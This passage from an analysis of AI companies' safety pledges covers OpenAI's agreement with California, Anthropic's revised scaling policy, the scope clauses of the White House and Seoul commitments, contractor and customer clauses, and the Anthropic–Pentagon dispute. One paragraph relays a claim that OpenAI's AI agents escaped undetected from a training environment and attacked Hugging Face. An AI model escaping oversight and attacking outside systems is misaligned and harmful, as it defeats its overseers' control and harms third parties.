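The critics accept that this was enough. A stricter reader might not, because the signed document requires one "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in October 2025, someone who was a director then should have left the corporation's board, and a newcomer like Christiano does not count. If it means at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. Critics of most pledges have less specific wording to work with.

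Other complaints could be justified without showing a breach of the memorandum. The *Report Card* objects to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and another director held shares. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, but it doesn't forbid conflicts. The critics also object that OpenAI removed safety from the wording of its mission. The memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere may not be a breach.

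The critics overstate the memorandum when they write that it requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The closest provision obliges the corporation to supply the resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board decides what those resources are, so it does not break this term by asking for little.

The most serious charge concerns the hack of Hugging Face. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI's AI agents escaped undetected from a training environment and attacked the platform shortly after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team. The committee oversees model development as well as release, so it is fair to ask what its members knew. California's attorney general is investigating the incident. The critics, who are not parties to the memorandum, can write letters and publish grades.

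### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's safety framework is a simpler case in one respect, because the same company made and withdrew the promise, with no merger or restructuring in between. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presents the policy as a promise to the public not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would therefore have to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such general promise.

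#### What changed

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest independent account. Besides the pause, Anthropic dropped its commitment to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models, and now only recommends such security for the whole industry. It also no longer promises a written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

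In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduces a public roadmap of safety goals, which "are not hard commitments". It also introduces a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, which must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when people worried about AI would most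 like somebody to stop. Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do the least good in that situation.

Anthropic judges which situation it is in and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. An outsider would find it very hard to prove that the conditions for a delay had been met.

#### Who could change it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of the directors. Anthropic had this rule before it revised the policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for dropping an earlier promise to define certain warning signs in advance, and asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it. A spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time", saying that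 the company has a defined process for changing it.

The process prevents a manager from quietly weakening the policy before a product launch, but it doesn't limit what the board may remove or give anyone outside the company a vote. In April 2026 the trustees gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But under the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board still only has to consult the trustees about policy changes.

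The old policy also had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. In February, Anthropic amended the policy instead of using the clause. Its power to amend made the clause unnecessary, because amending required no misconduct by a competitor. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

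#### The company's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the new policy in its announcement: tests cannot clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, Washington has turned against regulation, and one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more advanced models. Two weeks earlier, it had published an example of the first problem. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold, but Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of policy updates that ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult".

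Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds an argument about incentives in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model dangerous would have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the line, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A report with no automatic consequences should be easier to write honestly. This argument is plausible, but it also counts against almost any promise that would be damaging to keep.

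Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this impression amounted to a promise. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes an earlier online exchange in which an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him the policy bound the company. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

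Habryka's conversations were private, but the exchange with Hubinger is on record, and outsiders would expect senior researchers to understand their employer's policy. Their assurances probably don't legally bind Anthropic through apparent authority, since anyone who read the policy could see that the board might change it. The critics' moral case is stronger. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises, and that the company benefited enormously from the impression its senior employees had of the policy.

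Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wrong to publish it and then escape blame. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Williams and Freund also prefer honesty to a commitment Anthropic would not have followed, but they think it could have promised more things within its own power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

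Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it promised. The written text supports reading it as a promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short, and nobody has shown that the company trained a model in violation of that rule before February. What employees reportedly told people supports reading it as a promise to keep the rule in force even when it became inconvenient. If that was the promise, Anthropic broke it by changing the policy.

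Anthropic disclosed smaller breaches in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside firm is to check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. These arrangements help catch departures from the current policy but don't protect against a change to the policy itself.

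In November 2026 Anthropic did slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the news came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, and that the company's shares rose. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks and a rising share price probably do not meet that test. The delay does show that a company can hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic had made explicit in an April revision of the policy. But the public had no right to the delay, and would have had no right to complain if training had gone ahead.

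### Unclear parties and changeable promises

These promises failed, or could fail, for two reasons. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether stating more exactly who was bound would have changed the outcome.

| Promise | Was it unclear who was bound? | Could the promisor change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reported conditions of 2014 | Yes, once DeepMind's technology had merged with Google's | No, if the founders' consent was needed |
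| Google's AI Principles | No | Yes |
| Inflection's Seoul promise | Only as regards the staff who had left | Partly, if it published its reasons |
| xAI's Seoul promise | Yes, as regards SpaceX | Partly, if it published its reasons |
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes, after the restructuring | Yes |
| OpenAI's computing promise | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Slightly; the corporation has duties but is not a party | No |
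| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | No | Yes |

xAI's pledge would also bind SpaceX if it were worded to cover "xAI and any company that controls it" and SpaceX agreed. The 2014 conditions could have named Google Cloud. Inflection could have required its senior researchers to honour its pledges wherever they worked next, though few would have accepted such a contract.

Everyone knew which company had made Google's weapons pledge and which had made Anthropic's promise to pause, so no definition of "we" would have preserved either one. Each company changed its mind, and neither needed anyone else's consent. OpenAI's memorandum does give California's attorney general a power of consent, but he obtained it because OpenAI needed his cooperation, and the terms he secured mostly concern boards, notices and meetings. The promise to stop competing stayed in the Charter, which OpenAI can still revise.

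## Company cases: which models, contractors and customers are covered

A pledge's scope clause specifies which models, products or activities it covers, and the company usually decides whether a new model falls under it. The company can act outside that scope without withdrawing or revising the pledge. Contractors and customers create a similar gap, because they can do things with the company's models that the company promised not to do itself.

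### More powerful than what?

The scope clauses in the two rounds of White House commitments limit only the commitments that mention particular models, such as the promises to test new models and report on them. In the July text, those commitments apply to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one must be more powerful than. In the September text, a new model only has to be more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the ...".

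Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power. The best model on the market scores 80 and belongs to a company called Northlight. The best model from a competitor, Southmoor, scores 60. The two companies then build three new models.

| New model | Score | Covered by the July clause? | Covered by the September clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, Northlight's new flagship | 85 | Yes, it beats the industry's 80 | Yes, it beats Northlight's 80 |
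| Wren, Northlight's cheaper model | 78 | No | No |
| Lark, Southmoor's new flagship | 70 | No | Yes, it beats Southmoor's 60 |

The July clause doesn't cover Southmoor because the company is behind its competitors. Southmoor could rise from 60 to 80 in a series of releases without owing a safety report on any of them, and to 85 once Northlight had released Heron. The drafters may have thought that a model weaker than those already on sale adds little danger. That is reasonable if the weaker model has equally good safeguards, but a company struggling to catch up may have spent less on them.

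The September clause closes this gap, which makes sense for signatories that included Cohere, Stability AI and other companies behind the leaders. But it leaves a different gap. Wren is more powerful than Lark, yet neither clause covers it because Northlight has already built a better model.

The words "current" and "frontier" in the clauses are also ambiguous. "Current" could mean as of July 2023 or as of the day a company releases its model. If it means July 2023, the July clause has covered nearly every major model since, because almost all of them are better than GPT-4 was then. "Frontier" suggests a standard that changes over time, and most commentators have read the clause that way.

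"Overall" is difficult to apply because models don't improve evenly. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the March and May versions of the same model. The May version scored higher on a coding test (75.6% against 70.4%) but lower on a mathematics competition (83.0% against 86.7%) and slightly lower on graduate-level science questions. Whether it was more powerful overall depends on how much weight each test deserves, and neither clause provides a way to decide that.

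### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The March version of that model caused the best-documented dispute over what a pledge covers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so by its own account the model was above the industry frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that it was almost certainly within the scope of the July commitments, which require reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". Google had also affirmed a similar reporting duty at Seoul, but it published no report with the model.

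On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to TechCrunch. According to TIME, she described the release as experimental and said Google would offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, at the full launch. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

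Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. He called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it published a 17-page version with specific test results and a reference to unnamed outside testers. The model became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and a longer report followed later that month.

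#### The lawmakers' letter and Google DeepMind's reply

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They rejected the excuse that the model was experimental, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". They demanded that Google DeepMind define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, set a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

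Google DeepMind answered that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. It said that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by other outside testers, which it told TIME included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

#### What depended on the label

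Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro within about two weeks of the model's June release, if a public release begins when a company declares its product finished. If it begins when the public can use the model, the first report was three weeks late and the full report three months late.

The second reading is much more convincing. The July commitments refer to "public releases", and offering a model to hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe as anything else. Google also changed its labels. In a footnote to its May card, it said that the model it had previously called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". Google therefore published a safety card for a model whose experimental status was supposed to make a card premature. A preview can also have a safety report from the start. One month before Gemini's release, OpenAI published its *GPT-4.5 System Card*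 (2025) for a model it was releasing as a "research preview".

Google's better defence is that neither pledge sets a deadline, so a company that publishes a promised report three weeks after the release has not clearly broken its word. Most people would still expect the report by the time they start using the model, because it is supposed to help them decide whether the model is safe to use.

The other charges vary in strength. The Seoul text calls for companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google says it did. It calls for them to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the British institute late access was not in itself a breach. The text also calls for companies to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment, if they do. In April Google did not answer reporters who asked about this. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of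 the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain the role of governments. The second charge seems right for the months between April and August. In August Google answered the question, but to a journalist and not in the model card.

The exchange also bears on whether "Google" on the Seoul list includes Google DeepMind. The lawmakers wrote to DeepMind's head about promises they attributed to Google, and DeepMind referred to "our" commitments in its reply without denying that it was the signatory. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He acknowledged that other companies appeared to have broken their promises too. No official body ruled on the complaint.

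### GPT-4.1, the model below the frontier

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on many tests.

GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier. In a comparison Google published in May, it answered 66.3% of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 84.0% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and solved 54.6% of a set of real software problems, against Gemini's 63.8%. Whether the July 2023 clause covered GPT-4.1 depends on the meaning of "current". If it means the frontier at the time of a model's release, the clause did not cover GPT-4.1. If it means the frontier in July 2023, the clause did cover it, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, and OpenAI owed the public a report. The Seoul text defines frontier AI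 as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it would have covered GPT-4.1 if it had tied with them, but not when it was clearly behind.

The objection to OpenAI's decision is about safety more than wording. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but not enough to prevent its release. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model's risks were higher. A scope clause that compares a model with its competitors can exempt the model from testing because the competitors are strong, regardless of how much harm someone could do with it.

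A clause with a fixed standard would avoid this problem. It might cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or any model that testing shows to have dangerous abilities. Legislators have preferred fixed standards when defining covered models, though a fixed threshold can go out of date.

A company can also narrow its duty by deciding what counts as one model. Google announced it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would exclude versions Google had trained further for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the model in the report.

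### Models that stay inside the company

All of these arguments concern models that the public can use. Companies also use models internally, especially for AI research, and may do so for months before releasing them or without ever releasing them.

The July 2023 commitments treat unreleased models inconsistently. The promises to red-team and to report apply to "major public releases", while the promise to protect model weights applies specifically to unreleased models. A company could therefore keep its commitments by securing the weights of a powerful internal model, without testing the model or disclosing that it exists.

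The September clause has an even odder result, because it refers to the best model a company has "produced", not the best it has released. Suppose Northlight builds a model that scores 95 and keeps it for its own researchers. It can then release Heron, which at 85 is more powerful than anything on the market, without owing a report, because it has already produced a better model. The July clause would still cover Heron, since it mentions "currently released models". The September text probably wasn't meant to reward secrecy, but a company could defend this reading.

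Public safety reports may also omit the version that employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. Testing how reliably the public version refuses dangerous requests would not show how these models respond to them.

The Seoul commitments have a wider scope. A promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks are too high also covers internal models, since a company has to develop a model before anyone can use it. The word "deploy" alone may cover them too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some explicitly included internal use. These texts are laws, not pledges, but they make it harder for a company to insist that a model used throughout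 its own offices has not been deployed.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company is keeping a pledge about internal models, because those models have no public release date. When Gemini 2.5 Pro became available in March 2025, campaigners could count the days until Google published its model card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who oversees them. Some of this could go in public documents and the rest in private reports to regulators. A pledge that adopted this list would at least allow outsiders to learn that there was an internal model to ask about.

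### Contractors

Developers also depend on other firms. Data-labelling companies hire people to write, sort and grade the examples used in training, outside evaluators test finished models, and software vendors provide services such as computing and managing customer records. The White House commitments of 2023 do not mention contractors, but their security promises affect some of these firms indirectly.

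The July text reserves access to unreleased weights for "those whose job function requires it", which can include contractors and exclude employees who don't need the weights. The promised programme against insider threats should cover contractors too, since security specialists normally count a contractor with authorized access as an insider. A company that monitored only its employees would not fully keep that promise.

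How much this matters depends on the contractor's work:

- Data labellers see examples and a model's answers but seldom need its weights, so a company keeps its promise by giving them no access. They may still learn what an unreleased model can do, and the promise doesn't protect that information.
- Outside evaluators can usually test a model by sending it questions. If an evaluator needs the weights themselves, the company has to provide them in an "appropriately secure environment".
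- Cloud providers may store the weights on their own machines. The promise of secure storage applies wherever the weights are, so a developer that chose a careless provider would be in breach.
- Vendors of billing or analytics software have no weights, and the promise doesn't concern them at all.

Where the promise does affect a contractor's work, the contractor's conduct matters only as evidence of whether the developer kept its word.

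#### Kenyan data labellers

In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for such material. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Several said the work had traumatized them. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for their pay and for looking after their mental health. Sama had ended the work early, in February 2022.

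OpenAI had already published its Charter, in which it promised to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That includes the labellers, but a promise about the eventual benefits of a technology doesn't specify a wage for the people who help build it, and critics could not show that OpenAI had broken it. The later White House commitments would not have helped much. They mention workers once, where companies promise to support education and training that lets workers "prosper from the benefits of AI".

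OpenAI's answer fits the ordinary legal rule that a business is not liable for its contractor's wrongs. It is less satisfying as an account of responsibility, because OpenAI chose the material, the contractor and the price, and a different choice on any of these could have made the work less harmful. But OpenAI had made no promise that covered these choices, so the workers' clearest claims were against Sama, which had promised the public nothing about OpenAI's models.

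#### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a firm that analysed use of OpenAI's developer platform website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who built products with OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that the intruder had not entered OpenAI's systems, and that no conversations, passwords or payment details were affected. It stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for its vendors.

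The breach didn't violate OpenAI's promise to protect model weights, because Mixpanel had no weights. Customers could fairly complain that OpenAI had given their details to a firm that lost them, but their complaint would rest on privacy law or OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI had made no comparable public pledge to protect customers' names.

OpenAI's response was still the right kind of remedy for a gap in a pledge. Although OpenAI could not bind Mixpanel to its public promises, it could make security a condition of doing business with its vendors.

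### How a flow-down clause works

A flow-down clause turns a company's promise into a duty for the firms it deals with. Suppose Northlight has pledged to restrict access to its weights. It hires a testing firm, which rents computers from a cloud provider. Northlight's contract with the testing firm might read: "The contractor will give access to the weights only to staff who need it, will report any unauthorized access within 24 hours, and will include this clause in every subcontract that involves the weights."

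The last part extends the duty beyond the first contractor. The testing firm has to put the same terms in its contract with the cloud provider, and the provider has to do the same if it brings in anyone else. If the testing firm leaves the clause out, the provider owes nobody this duty, and the testing firm breaches its contract with Northlight even if the weights remain safe.

Suppose an employee of the cloud provider copies the weights. The provider has broken its contract with the testing firm, and the testing firm is probably liable to Northlight, depending on whether the firm promised a result or only reasonable care. Northlight can demand compensation from the testing firm or end their contract. Northlight is not a party to the subcontract, so it may not be able to sue the provider under it unless the subcontract gives Northlight that right.

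The clause doesn't change the position of the public, who can accuse Northlight of breaking its pledge but usually can't enforce its contracts with suppliers. It gives Northlight a way to keep its promise and somebody to blame if it fails. It doesn't excuse the failure, and readers should be suspicious of a company that claims it does. Similarly, under European data protection law, a firm that processes personal data for another must pass its duties on to any subcontractor and stays fully liable if the subcontractor fails.

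A flow-down clause also needs enforcement. Northlight should have the right to inspect the provider's records and must use it. Otherwise it will learn about the copied weights only if the provider decides to report them.

### Robots and their buyers

The same type of clause can bind customers. In October 2022, six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics) pledged in an open letter not to weaponize their mobile general-purpose robots or the software they develop for advanced robots, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the danger. They did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

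The companies' promise about their own conduct is quite clear. If Boston Dynamics fitted a gun to one of its robots, it would be in breach. The promise about customers is weaker. A company that sells a robot to a farmer who later attaches a rifle has probably not broken its promise, as long as it didn't know about the plan and gave no help. If the company repaired the robot for him after seeing the rifle, it would have supported him.

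A company can bind some customers through its sales terms. Boston Dynamics' terms forbid buyers from using its robots as weapons, so a buyer who does this breaks a contract with the company. But someone who buys a robot second-hand may never have agreed to the terms, and the manufacturer may not know who owns the robot.

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a robot dog that carried a rifle and looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. If that is true, and it did not help in any other way, the company kept its pledge even though someone turned its product into a weapon. Proving otherwise would require sales records that only Unitree and its distributors have.

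The pledge also leaves out affiliates. Boston Dynamics belongs to the Hyundai Motor Group, which includes the tank manufacturer Hyundai Rotem. Nobody would expect the letter to stop Hyundai Rotem from building tanks, but it is less clear whether Hyundai Rotem could use Boston Dynamics' technology in an armed robot. Boston Dynamics would find it hard to help without supporting others in weaponizing its work. Software is also difficult to cover, because anyone can download Open Robotics' best-known product for free, and the licence determines what users may do with it.

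### Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict over a customer's use of AI is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It led to two court rulings in 2026, one in favor of each side.

#### The contract terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. The Pentagon had used special versions of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to a usage policy less restrictive than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

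These restrictions worked like a flow-down clause, passing from Anthropic down to the military. The court found that they were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have complained of a breach, but it might never have found out. The Americans under surveillance would have had no rights under the contract.

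In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the Pentagon formally applied the label.

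#### The arguments

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not be enough. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

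The Pentagon believed a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations, and it worried about depending on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights in a memorandum. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he thought raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

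The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argued more broadly that a company may criticize the government and decline its business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive. It supports the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic did not dispute, but gives much less support to penalizing a supplier that states its terms openly and offers to leave.

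#### The rulings

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military installed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

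*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The case concerned a broader procurement law of 2018, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

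On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception and so does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

A company that promises "our models will refuse" has to train them to refuse, and the court's majority treated this sort of training as something the company does to the product. That fits the view that the pledge binds the developer, not the model. But under the majority's reasoning, keeping the promise could also count as evidence that the company is a risk to a customer who wants the model to comply.

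The label also affected Anthropic's other customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts and prohibited its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. In effect, this prohibition was a flow-down clause that countered Anthropic's own. It was much easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's contractors depend on it for business, whereas Anthropic could only stop supplying a customer that said it had alternatives.

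On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the meantime the September ruling stands, and any company that replaces Anthropic faces the choice Henderson described between accepting the secretary's terms and risking the same label.

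## Pledges signed by scientists, staff and executives

Scientists and engineers sometimes make pledges in their own names. These pledges bind the signers but usually not their employers, which is the reverse of how a company pledge usually works.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another scientist warned that the bacteria could escape.

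In a July 1974 letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues proposed that scientists throughout the world "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One type would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics that normally kill them. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The signers also warned that experiments with animal DNA should "not be undertaken lightly" (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), but they did not ask scientists to defer them.

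In the letter's main sentence, the eleven signers committed themselves to holding back and asked others to join them. Several signers ran laboratories that could have done the experiments, but they could not commit anyone else. They wrote "on behalf of and with the endorsement of" a division of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. This endorsement made the letter harder to ignore, but the council had no experiments of its own to pause because it did not run the laboratories where the work would take place.

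Signers who moved to another university were still bound, because they had promised not to do certain experiments wherever they worked. Nobody inspected laboratories, and no breach came to light before the scientists met again. The field was small enough that publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its risks, and that a few experiments should still wait. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this meeting, which individual scientists organized, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later.

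#### From scientists to funded institutions

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles. The guidelines were binding for research that the NIH funded, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. A university that wanted the money had to set up a committee to review the risks. Scientists now had to follow the rules if the NIH paid for their work but not if a company did, regardless of whether they had signed the Berg letter or even heard of Asilomar.

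Herbert Boyer was a university researcher when he signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In April 1976 he co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. This did not break his pledge, because the pause had ended at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But the guidelines that replaced it were voluntary for private companies, so they did not legally bind research that Genentech funded itself.

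The NIH could withdraw funding from researchers who broke its guidelines. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified while trying to copy the gene for insulin. They destroyed the material, and the public learned of the breach months later from an article in *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. A newspaper exposed him, and he lost federal grants after an NIH inquiry.

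Laboratory staff and neighbours had no say in any of this. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, objected in *Gene Implantation* that "a small group of molecular-biology research directors" had started the discussion, although everyone was exposed to the risks. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments. The following year it passed rules that applied to anyone doing such work in the city, regardless of who funded it. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that such local rules did not hold research back, but made it possible for the commercial biotechnology industry to operate around Boston.

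### The physicists' boycott of missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began collecting signatures for a boycott. The signers called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, promised neither to seek nor to accept money from it, and encouraged their colleagues to do the same.

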